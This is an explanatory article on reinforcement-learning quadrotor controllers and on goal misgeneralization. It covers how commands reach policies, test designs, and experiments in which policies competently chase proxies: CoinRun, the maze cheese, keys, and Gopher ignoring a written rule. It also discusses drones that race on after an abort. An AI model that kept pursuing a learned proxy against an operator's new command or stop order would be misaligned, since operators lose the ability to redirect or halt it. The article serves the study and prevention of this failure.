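# Reinforcement-learning flight controllers and commands outside their training objectives

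## What a learned flight controller sees, and what counts as ignoring a command

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts in an environment and receives a score for what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that later attempts score higher. Engineers use the method to fly quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers, and it can produce controllers that fly very well. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues reported in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that their drone Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

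Training of this kind fixes the task in advance, but an aircraft in service also receives commands while it flies, such as to change destination, stay below a certain speed, or stop. How a learned controller responds to such a command depends on how it was trained and on whether the command reaches it at all.

### How a policy learns to fly through gates

Take a quadrotor that must fly through a series of square gates as fast as it can. The trained part of its controller is the policy, a function (usually a neural network) that turns a list of numbers about the current situation into a control action. The list of numbers is the observation. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained a racing policy whose observation has 40 numbers:

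- the drone's attitude, meaning which way it is tilted and turned (6 numbers)
- its velocity (3)
- its body rates, the speeds at which it is rolling, pitching and yawing (3)
- the action that the policy produced one step earlier (4)
- the positions of the next gate's four corners, relative to the drone (12)
- the positions of the following gate's corners, relative to the next gate (12)

Each action is four numbers: the total thrust of the propellers and the desired body rate around each of the three axes. The policy computes a new action many times a second. In the racing simulation of *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it does so 50 times a second, so a drone at 80 km/h covers about 44 centimetres between actions.

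Other racing policies use similar inputs. Swift's observation has 31 numbers and includes the drone's position on the track but only one gate. The policy in *MonoRace* (2026) takes 24 numbers, including the position and direction of the gate after the current one. The designer chooses how many gates to include. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a format that could hold any number of future gates, and its policy used two. This choice limits which commands a policy can respond to. If a race official moves the fifth gate while the drone is approaching the first, a policy that observes only the next two gates cannot respond until the fifth gate is one of them.

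Training also needs a reward, which is a score for every step. Green and colleagues took their observation and the outline of their reward from *Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024). The main term is progress, *d*(*t*−1) − *d*(*t*), where *d* is the distance to the centre of the next gate, so the drone earns reward by getting closer and loses it by moving away. Passing through the exact centre of a gate earns 1, and passing closer to the frame earns less. A crash subtracts 4. Small penalties discourage fast rotation and jerky control.

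The controller learns in a simulator over many episodes, each a single run of the task from a start state to success, a crash or a time limit. Swift's episodes lasted up to 1,500 steps. At first the network's weights are random and the simulated drone tumbles to the ground. After each batch of flights, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward predicted by a second network, the critic. It then makes actions that led to more reward than predicted more likely. Green and colleagues ran 96 simulated drones in parallel for 500 million steps, which took about two hours on one graphics card. Training this way on real aircraft would be impractical because a single crash at racing speed often destroys the drone.

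The reward is used only during training. It is not among the 40 numbers the policy receives, and the policy does not need it to fly. Kaufmann and colleagues put only the policy network on the drone, not the critic. So an operator who wants a slower flight this afternoon cannot get one just by adding a speed penalty to the reward. Either the policy must be retrained with the penalty, or the operator must convey the request to the aircraft some other way.

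### Where commands enter

A conventional autopilot divides flight among layers, each of which passes a target to the layer below. A mission planner at the top holds the list of waypoints, and guidance turns that list into a path with a target position and velocity for each moment. *Controller Diagrams*, in the documentation for the open-source drone autopilot PX4, shows the remaining layers. A position controller compares the target position with the drone's actual position and outputs a target velocity. A velocity controller turns that into an acceleration, which the software converts into a thrust and an attitude. An attitude controller outputs target body rates, and a rate controller produces them using the motors.

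Three kinds of command matter here, and this arrangement usually handles each in a particular place. A new waypoint changes where the aircraft should go. It enters at the top, and the attitude and motor layers work exactly as before. A new limit, such as a maximum speed, a ceiling or a closed zone, keeps the destination but restricts how the aircraft may get there. PX4 enforces its maximum horizontal speed in one identifiable place, by clipping the velocity setpoint from the position controller. An abort replaces the task with something else, such as hovering, flying home or landing. It normally enters above all the controllers, as a switch between flight modes.

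A learned policy replaces some of these layers, which may remove the point where a command used to enter. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, compared policies at three levels. The highest outputs a velocity and leaves the rest to a conventional control stack, the middle one outputs thrust and body rates, and the lowest sets the thrust of each rotor. The middle level kept the agility of direct rotor control and coped better with an aircraft that differed from the simulated one. Racing policies commonly use this level, including Green and colleagues' policy. The only layer below their policy is Betaflight, standard drone firmware that turns thrust and body rates into motor commands.

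The level of the policy's output makes a large difference for speed limits. If the policy outputs a velocity, the autopilot can clip it as it always did, but thrust and body-rate outputs include no requested velocity to clip. The policy's observation includes the drone's actual velocity but not the maximum permitted velocity.

Waypoint commands work better, because a policy that flies toward a target needs an input that gives the target's position. Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017), in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a quadrotor policy only to fly to the origin of the coordinate system. To send the real drone elsewhere, they subtracted the waypoint's location from the drone's position before passing it to the policy. The policy then received the same numbers as if the waypoint were the origin, and the drone flew to the four corners of a one-metre square with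 minor tracking errors. This works because open air is the same everywhere. It would be less safe for a waypoint much farther away than any starting position in training, because the policy would receive numbers outside its training distribution, the range of situations it met while learning.

An operator could in principle also redirect the drone in Green and colleagues' work by supplying different gate corners, since these come from software outside the policy. Their camera-based version instead uses an 84-by-84-pixel image in which the next gate has full brightness and later gates are dimmer, so the operator would have to change the route by changing the gates' brightness. Even when an input could carry a command, the policy may not respond to it, as Green and colleagues' own tests of policies trained on a single track show.

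Neither version has an input for an abort command. The closest substitute would be a false gate placed somewhere harmless, which the drone would presumably try to fly through at speed.

PX4, an ordinary autopilot, has two experimental learned controllers that raise the same questions. According to PX4's *Neural Networks*, the first replaces the whole control chain down to the motors. Its 15 inputs are the goal position minus the current position, the attitude, the velocity and the body rates. A waypoint can be supplied as the goal position, but there is no input for a limit or an abort. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) explains that the rest of the autopilot remains in place around this controller. The second controller, RAPTOR, receives its targets as messages. If none arrives for 200 milliseconds, PX4 sets the target to the drone's current position with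 zero velocity, which amounts to an instruction to stop and hover. Ordinary code makes that substitution, and the policy receives the result as another target. Both controllers run as flight modes, so an abort can also work by switching to a mode that uses a different controller.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose the drone is approaching a gate when an operator moves its next waypoint three metres to the left. The policy may obey, which here means only that its actions change and the drone flies to the new place. The drone may instead continue to the old gate as smoothly as before, lose control and crash, or wobble without reaching either place. It is also possible that the new waypoint never reached the policy, because the observation has no number that could encode it.

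Machine-learning researchers call the middle two goal misgeneralization and capability failure. Both occur in situations unlike those of training. In goal misgeneralization, the policy competently pursues the wrong goal, while in a capability failure it stops behaving competently. The standard illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to play a video game where it had to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the game character still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally passed the coin by and ran to the right-hand end. If the character had fallen into the first pit, that would have been a capability failure.

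These two failures need different fixes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that making a policy more competent can worsen goal misgeneralization, because the policy then pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Better handling in gusty wind will help a drone that crashes on its way to the new waypoint, but a drone that is heading for the old gate will only reach that gate more reliably.

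In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a policy pursued the wrong goal competently or stopped flying competently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal often leads to a loss of capability as well. A drone that flies competently toward an old gate will still crash if someone has since put up a net in its path. The wreck looks the same in either case, so the investigator needs data from the seconds before the crash.

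A missing input belongs to neither category. Swift's observation, for example, contains nothing about the other drone in the race, and Kaufmann and colleagues write that Swift flies for the fastest expected finish whatever the opponent does. Four of its ten defeats came from collisions with the opponent. It would be odd to say that Swift ignored the other drone, because its policy received no information about that drone, and more training with the same 31 numbers would not have supplied any.

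### Changing only the command

An experimenter can tell the outcomes apart by changing the command, keeping everything about the aircraft the same, and comparing what the policy does. This is straightforward in a simulator, where the experimenter can save the state at some point in the course and continue from it twice, once with the old command and once with the new one. Both runs should have the same wind and sensor noise, and the experimenter compares the first actions and the flights that follow. For Green and colleagues' policy, the previous action must also match because it is part of the observation. If a policy has a memory, its contents must match too.

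The clearest versions of this test use robot arms, not aircraft. The policies controlling the arms receive camera images and a written instruction, and they mostly learned by imitating demonstrations. Their success rates are weak evidence about flight, but the same method can be used to test flight controllers. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) keeps the starting state, scene and random seeds the same and changes only the instruction. Some of the new instructions name a different task in the same scene. With others, such as an empty instruction or one that names an absent object, the arm should not start at all. Of these conditions, those are the closest to an abort.

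The old and new commands must also call for visibly different behaviour. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *InstructMove* that many robot-arm tests do not meet this condition, because a policy can succeed without using the instruction if the table holds only one sensible object to pick up. Their scenes therefore always offer at least two feasible targets, only one of which fits the instruction. Likewise, a drone test cannot show whether the controller ignored a new command if the new waypoint lies on the old racing line, or if the new speed limit is above the speed the drone would have flown anyway.

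The command should also be physically possible to carry out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" only where the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. A drone two metres from a gate at racing speed cannot stop in front of it, whatever its policy outputs. A fair test would first establish that some controller could have carried out the new command from the same state.

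A controller's actions and the resulting flight both need checking, because either can mislead alone. *DeRail* (2026) studied robot arms whose instructions changed in the middle of a task, and compared the movements a policy produced from the same observation under four different instructions. The four movements nearly coincided in some states and pointed in clearly different directions in others, so testing a single state can give the wrong impression. Even where the instruction changed the action, the change could be too small, and some arms drifted partway toward the old object while others completed a task that was no longer requested. The experimenters discarded movements still queued from the old instruction so that these would not be mistaken for disobedience.

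For an aircraft, the possible results read as follows.

| Actions when only the command changes | Flight that follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Carries out the new command | The policy obeys |
| The same, or too little changed | Competent flight on the old task | The policy continues the old task |
| Different or the same | Crash, tumbling or aimless flight | The policy loses control |
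| Exactly the same in every state | Competent flight on the old task | The command has no input |

A policy that continues its old task and a policy with no input for the command look identical from the ground. Reading the list of inputs distinguishes them and takes only a minute, so it makes sense to do this before any flight test. Identifying loss of control requires examining the stages of the flight separately. Zhao and colleagues score a robot arm separately for reaching the correct object and for lifting it. One of their policies reached the right object fairly often but rarely lifted it, so it had used the instruction but failed at the handling. Similarly, a drone that turns toward its new waypoint and clips a pole on the way has used the command but failed to carry it out.

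## The view that a policy keeps pursuing the objective it was trained on

Researchers who study goal misgeneralization think a policy may well continue its old task when given a new one. They argue that two policies with different goals can behave identically in every training episode and earn the same reward, so training can produce either.

Suppose the next gate is always to the left on practice courses. One policy might turn toward the next gate after each pass, while another might always turn left and then line up with whatever gate comes into view. The two policies score the same until a course has a gate on the right.

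*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a proof of this. It takes two goals that have the same best policies in all training situations, but in some other situation, every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly by the first. A policy that pursues the second goal competently everywhere is also optimal for the first goal in training, so a training procedure that may return any capable, optimal policy may return this one. The proof shows that the failure can happen, but how often it does depends on which of the eligible policies real training algorithms tend to find.

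Goal misgeneralization is a separate problem from a badly written reward. If the designer rewards the wrong thing, the policy misbehaves and still scores well. In goal misgeneralization, the policy scores poorly on a correct reward once the situation changes.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold before this can happen:

1. Training must be diverse enough for the policy to learn robust skills. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions, which fail as soon as anything changes.
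2. There must be a proxy, meaning some other objective that goes along with the reward in training and comes apart from it later.

Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost every practical problem needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a policy may still learn the intended goal. Whether it learns that goal or a proxy depends on the inductive biases of the network and the algorithm, meaning their tendency to learn some patterns before others. Langosco and colleagues expect the policy to learn a proxy when the proxy is simpler to detect than the intended goal or offers more frequent rewards along the way. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

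### The formal definition

To call a goal wrong, one first has to say when a policy has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. Under the first explanation, the trajectory comes from something that pursues a reward. Under the second, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule for responding to observations that aims at nothing in particular. Each explanation gets a probability:

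*A*(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) · η(*R*), summed over possible rewards *R*

*D*(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) · η(*d*), summed over possible devices *d*

Here η is the prior, the weight of each reward or device before the trajectory is observed. A common choice makes *p*(τ | *R*) proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), so trajectories with higher reward are more likely. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and *A*(τ) is greater than *D*(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces.

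Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a small grid, using paths generated by rules rather than by trained policies. One kind of path went to the goal wherever it was, and another went to the goal's old location after it had moved. Both had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A third kind, which wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route, had a probability of 0.07. So comparing *A* and *D* detects competence, and the low reward then shows that the competence is directed at the wrong goal.

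The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, and Langosco and colleagues concede that a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose. In their video-game experiments, they instead proposed a plausible goal and checked whether the behaviour fitted it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls the definition semi-formal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A system's goal is any task it performs well, whether or not the network represents that task internally. The system counts as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. By this standard, a drone that flies to the old gate has misgeneralized its goal if brief retraining would make it fly to the new one.

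*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for a policy that learned to reach a goal in one corner of a fixed grid and got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, getting stuck is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiments on modified games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. The policies received only the screen image as input. Most trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which varied widely in everything except the feature under study.

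The first game was CoinRun, in which the policy ran past the moved coin. A character that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the fair comparison is with a policy that cannot see the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that the policy collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against a baseline of 55.50% for collecting it by accident, so seeing the coin made a difference of less than four percentage points.

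This behaviour fits a goal of reaching the end wall as well as a goal of running right, because the training levels also ended in a wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The character reached it 114 times and each time kept going right, through the wall. The critic, however, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to its output. The policy and the critic had trained together on one correct reward but had learned two different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

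In the second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the experimenters placed it at random, the mouse still went to that corner.

In a variant that removed location as a clue, the policy learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed anywhere in the maze. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The policy went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. Whether this is an error depends on what the designer meant, since the training reward fits "find the line" and "find the yellow thing" equally well.

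In the last game the policy collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. In test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the policy still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. The proxy, collecting keys, was a step toward the reward, and the policy achieved it more regularly than it earned the reward.

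Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in situations where nobody had moved an object. In one, a policy on a grid earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. Shields destroyed monsters but earned nothing. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were around for nearly all of that time. In test episodes, which differed only in lasting 200 steps, the policy often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A policy trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, correctly switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

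In another grid, the policy earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back more slowly when few were left. This policy never stopped learning. While it was still bad at cutting, cutting faster always earned more points. Once it became good at it, it cut down almost all the trees in most of its worlds, which put it in a situation it had not encountered before, and it earned close to nothing for a long time before it learned to cut less.

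A third case used an existing policy that was not designed to fail. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a 3D world where a partner often showed the way. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the policy followed it and did far worse than random movement. The policy received its recent reward as an input, so it had information at every step that it was going wrong. When the researchers turned the image upside down instead, the policy got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and it reduced the policy's performance much less.

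### How firmly the wrong goal holds

Some of the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading comes from Langosco and colleagues' own work. They retrained the CoinRun policy with the coin placed at random in 2% of the levels, which greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. The resulting policy collected coins anywhere in the level.

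The policy's reliance on location was harder to remove in the maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a region around the upper right corner and enlarged that region step by step. As the region grew, the policy got better at finding cheese placed anywhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised them, because the corner was no longer a perfect guide. The proxy probably persisted because heading for the corner still brought the mouse near the cheese, whereas running to the far end in the CoinRun levels with a random coin could miss the coin altogether. How a designer varies the target therefore seems to matter, as well as how often. Other work tries to choose training situations more cleverly; *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for those where the policy falls furthest short of the best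 possible result.

A single fixed goal also does not fully describe the maze policy's behavior. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had trained with cheese in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the distance from that square to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, and the mouse was more likely to go for nearby cheese.

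Mini and colleagues then found that 11 of the 128 channels in one of the network's middle layers tracked where the cheese was. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of those channels, often sent the mouse toward a place the experimenters chose, though not toward every place. So the network represented the cheese's location, but whether that location determined the mouse's route depended on the maze. If a flight policy behaves similarly, it might ignore a moved waypoint at 50 metres but respond to it at 10, and testing it at only one of those distances would lead to the wrong conclusion about the other.

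The yellow gem result has held up less well as evidence about what policies learn. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the screen to the 64-by-64 pixels the policy received made lines vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 policies in it. Most policies still chose a yellow gem over a red line. But when the alternative was a green line, many chose the line and others chose the gem, although the training runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on.

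Their explanation is that yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, so a policy can find a yellow line through either colour channel, and which one it uses is largely arbitrary. All 512 policies trained to find a white line were good at that task, but only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. For aircraft, this is a reason to test the particular network that will fly, because another trained with the same code and reward may behave differently when the task changes.

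### Goals that outlast retraining

Operators will often want to reuse a policy, because a drone trained on one mission can already fly, and training it further on a second mission is quicker than starting again. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, again used mazes to study what happens to the first goal after this further training.

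Each of their policies learned to reach an object of one colour and one shape, such as a red cross. Twelve policies had a single stage of training. Brown and Young then trained eight copies of each, every copy on a different second object, which gave 96 more policies and 108 in all. They tested every policy in 276 environments, each containing a different pair of objects, and counted how often the policy reached each object first across 100 episodes. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no policy had trained on.

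These policies made orderly choices between two objects, although nothing in training had taught them how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score, much like a chess rating, and assumed that the gap between two scores determines how often a policy picks one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of a policy's pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of 298 policies, including some that had trained with a distracting second object in the maze.

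The 89.73% figure depends on first watching a policy make choices. An operator would find it more useful to predict a policy's behaviour from its training history alone, and Brown and Young also built a model for that. Fitted to the whole set, it predicted the direction correctly in 87.71% of cases. A version given only the last stage of training fell to 77.28%, so the first stage still mattered. The order of the stages mattered much less overall, since a version that ignored it reached 87.10%. All of these figures include episodes in which the policy reached neither object. Without those episodes, accuracy was 79.03% for the full model and 71.69% for the last-stage version.

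One policy learned first to reach a blue diamond and then to reach a red cross. Afterwards it still favoured blue objects and diamonds much more than a policy trained only on the red cross did. Averaged over all the two-stage policies, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they would have without the first stage.

Brown and Young's model offers a possible explanation. It gives every feature a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its features' values until their sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn and the fixed level is 8, training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond a value of 4 each. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 4 each, without lowering the values of blue or diamond.

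The result is different when the two goals share a feature. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 4 each. A red cross is then already worth 4 because it is red, so the second stage adds only another 4, split evenly between red and cross. Red ends at 6 and cross at 2, whereas training only on the red cross would give each 4. The real policies showed the same effect, with the shared feature becoming stronger and the new one remaining weak.

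Good performance on a second mission is therefore poor evidence that a retrained flight policy has lost the goal of the first. Brown and Young's policies often did worse when the goal changed, then recovered quickly. The old goal affected behavior only later, when a policy met something that resembled it. Suppose a drone learns to inspect red towers and then red cranes. It may fly the crane mission perfectly by heading for red structures, then turn toward a red tower when one is nearby. An acceptance test should put features of the first mission in view during the second. It should also include cases where following what the two missions have in common leads to the wrong target.

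It is uncertain how far this applies to flight. Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed per policy, and each policy chose between two visible objects in an 8-by-8 maze. Their policies mostly generalised by shape, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze policy generalised by colour. A drone designer can conclude that old goals may persist, but cannot predict from these results which feature of an old mission the policy will keep pursuing.

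### From mazes to aircraft

In most of these experiments, the policy received no command. The experimenters moved the coin or the cheese, and the policy observed the new location through the same screen input as before. This is much closer to moving a gate on a race course than to imposing a speed limit or ordering an abort, which require something other than reaching a target.

A few cases come nearer to disobedience. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values, along with a written rule to give the answer once all values were known. When given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it first responded "What's 6?" The rule called for an immediate answer, but in all ten examples a question had come before the answer. The closest parallel in a physical task is a robot arm given a written instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced the instruction to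 put salad dressing in a basket with meaningless letters, and the model controlling the arm produced nearly the same movement as before. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports the same result for empty instructions and for instructions that named a different task. These policies had an input for commands but made little use of it. Like the robot arms described earlier, though, they learned mainly from demonstrations.

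Many flight policies receive the target's position directly as numbers, whereas the CoinRun policy had to discover from pixels that the coin mattered. In *RAPTOR* (2025), the operator sets the goal by offsetting the observations, as Hwangbo and colleagues did. If every position in the observation is relative to the target, the policy has no number for the gate's old location, so returning there is hard to learn. That proxy is easier to learn if the policy also receives its position on the track, as Swift's does. On a single familiar track, the drone's speed and attitude may also reveal its location, which makes single-track racing policies an important test.

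Langosco and colleagues' two conditions help narrow down what to expect. A policy that has flown only one course may not meet the first condition, because it has had too little variety to build robust skill. When a gate moves, it may well crash instead of flying smoothly to the old spot. A policy that has flown thousands of different courses has the skill, but the location of a gate can't serve as a proxy because it was different every time. On every course, though, the drone was supposed to go through the next gate as fast as possible and never stop. On this reasoning, a well-trained racing policy is more likely to keep flying as it did in training after a speed limit or an abort command than after a new waypoint.

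However, Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization fits an ignored abort badly. It requires a low score on the reward the designer intended, but a drone that races on after an abort still earns the full reward for progress. The policy is doing what training rewarded, and the fault is that the reward never covered aborts. The first fix is to include the abort command in the policy's observations and reward. The failure would be goal misgeneralization only if a policy trained that way still raced on after an abort in some new situation.

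Mistakes also have worse consequences in flight, since a quadrotor heading for the wrong place can hit a wall within a second, while a mouse in the wrong corner only loses points. The experiments also don't provide a failure rate that applies to aircraft. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are of little use for estimating how often it happens in practice.

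## The view that training on varied commands produces obedience

Researchers who train robots to reach many different goals tend to treat an ignored command as a gap in the training data. In the video game CoinRun, the coin stayed in one place throughout training, so a policy lost no reward by ignoring it. A drone that flies to its old gate instead of the commanded one likewise lost no reward in training by ignoring the command. On this view, the fix is to train the drone on enough different gates that it loses reward when it flies to the wrong one.

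Proponents of this view accept Langosco and colleagues' conditions for goal misgeneralization but argue that varied commands remove one of them, the proxy. If the target moves in every episode, flying to where the gate usually is no longer earns reward, and few simple proxies are left. The retrained CoinRun policy, which ignored the coin much less often, fits this view well.

### The command as an input

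A fixed-objective policy chooses an action from the state alone, while a command-conditioned policy also receives a command. Researchers write the latter as π(*a* | *s*, *g*), the probability of action *a* in state *s* under command *g*. The command is usually a waypoint, though some policies take a speed setting.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, describe the usual way to train one. Each episode starts by drawing a starting state *s*₀ and a goal *g* from a distribution *p*(*s*₀, *g*). The policy receives the goal at every step, and the reward *r*_g depends on it. Training looks for the policy with the highest average score:

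*J*(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · *r*_g(*s*_t, *a*_t) ], averaged over *s*₀ and *g* drawn from *p*(*s*₀, *g*)

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Averaging reward over goals penalises disobedience. Suppose the commanded waypoint is on the left in half the episodes and on the right in the other half, and reaching it earns 1 point. A policy that always flies left averages 0.5, while one that follows the command averages 1. If the waypoint is on the left in 99% of episodes, however, always flying left averages 0.99, so following the command adds only 0.01. The incentive to obey therefore depends on how often each command appears, as well as on the number of different commands.

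In this set-up the goal stays fixed for the whole episode, so training never includes a change of command. This need not be a serious problem if the policy has no memory, because its action then depends only on the present state and the present command. When an operator moves the waypoint in mid-flight, the policy receives the same inputs as if the episode had started in that state with the new waypoint. How well it responds therefore depends on whether training included that combination of state and command, or one close to it.

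### One value function for many goals

Nobody can train on every combination, so the view also requires that learning about some goals carries over to others. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) explains how this can happen. An ordinary value function *V*(*s*), such as the critic in the racing work, estimates how much reward will follow from state *s* when there is a single goal. A spot two metres in front of a gate has a high value if the drone should fly through that gate and a low value if it should go somewhere else. A universal value function *V*(*s*, *g*) takes the goal *g* as a second input, so when the goal changes, the same network ranks the available actions differently without retraining.

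One of their training methods works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and fill in the values that are known.
2. Find a short list of numbers for each state and another for each goal, such that multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results comes close to the value in the table.
3. Train one network to produce a state's list from a description of the state, and another to do the same for goals.

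The two networks can estimate the value of a state and goal that never occurred together, because each produces its list and the product of the lists is the estimate. Schaul and colleagues tried this in a 7-by-7 grid with deadly lava squares. They trained on half of the possible goals, chosen at random, and the estimates for the other half were good enough to act on. In a maze of four rooms, a network trained only on goals in three of them could guide a program to goals in the fourth.

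The researchers attribute the result in the lava grid to similar goals having similar descriptions and to the training goals being spread over the whole space. In the maze, the method relied on the network having already encountered the fourth room as a location, though not as a destination. Both worlds were tiny and the researchers supplied the correct values, so the results demonstrate the principle but give little evidence of how far it extends in flight.

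### Storing a miss as a success

If the reward is given only for arrival, an untrained drone almost never reaches a waypoint five metres away, so nearly every episode gets the same score and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight relabelling, which stores a failed attempt as a success at reaching the place where it ended. They compare it to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

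Suppose the waypoint is at (5, 0) metres and the drone ends up at (3, 1). The drone loses 1 point for each step until it arrives.

1. The policy flies the episode with (5, 0) as its command. The algorithm stores every step with its state, command, action, next state and reward, which is −1 throughout.
2. The algorithm picks a place that the drone did reach, such as its final position, (3, 1).
3. It copies the stored steps, replaces the command with (3, 1) and recalculates the rewards. The last step now earns 0 instead of −1.
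4. It trains on both versions.

The place in step 2 can be any later point of the flight, as *GCHR* (2025), a more recent paper on the method, defines it. One bad flight can therefore supply examples for many waypoints.

The relabelled copy is valid because the command affects the policy's actions but not how the aircraft responds to them. But the training algorithm must be able to learn from actions the policy chose under a different command. PPO, which is used to train many quadrotor policies, learns only from the policy's latest behaviour, so it cannot use relabelled flights this way.

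Relabelling can make a large difference. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested it on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a row and the goal is a particular pattern. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it easily solved rows of up to 50, which have about a million billion possible patterns. Their simulated robot arm also learned to push, slide and lift objects to commanded positions, and the policies then worked on a physical arm.

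The relabeling method suits waypoints because every position the drone passes through is a possible waypoint. It helps less with an abort command, because a racing drone that never stops produces no flights that the algorithm could relabel as a successful hover. A designer would have to get those examples some other way.

### Why a new waypoint often resembles an old one

Low-level flight controllers have an advantage that requires no special algorithm, because their designers usually supply the waypoint as a difference from the current position, as Hwangbo and colleagues did. The policy receives this error, which is the remaining distance in each direction, and many different waypoints produce the same error.

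Take a drone moving along a line, and suppose training covered errors of up to 10 metres.

| Drone at | Waypoint at | Error the policy receives | Covered in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 12 m | 2 m | Yes |
| 10 m | 13 m | 3 m | Yes |
| 110 m | 113 m | 3 m | Yes |
| 10 m | 30 m | 20 m | No |

Moving the waypoint from 12 to 13 metres changes the error from 2 to 3, a value the policy received many times in training. The third row also gives an error of 3, so the policy's input is one it was trained on even if no training flight went beyond 50 metres. A policy that received the two positions separately would get 110 and 113, both new.

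Ordinary software can solve the problem in the last row by clipping the error to 10 metres before the policy receives it. The drone then flies as if the waypoint were 10 metres ahead until it is that close. In two or three dimensions, the software should shorten the error vector without changing its direction, because clipping each component separately can turn the drone off course. For a waypoint 20 metres ahead and 5 metres to the left, separate clipping gives 10 and 5, so the drone heads 27 degrees to the left instead of 14.

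Clipping does not help with unfamiliar combinations of inputs. Suppose a drone has learned to stop at its waypoints, so in training it was always moving slowly when it came within 3 metres of one. An operator then places a new waypoint 3 metres behind the drone while it is flying at 15 metres per second. Training included errors of 3 metres and speeds of 15 metres per second, but never both together. The drone may still turn around sensibly, since networks often handle inputs between or near familiar ones, but its training gives no particular reason to expect this.

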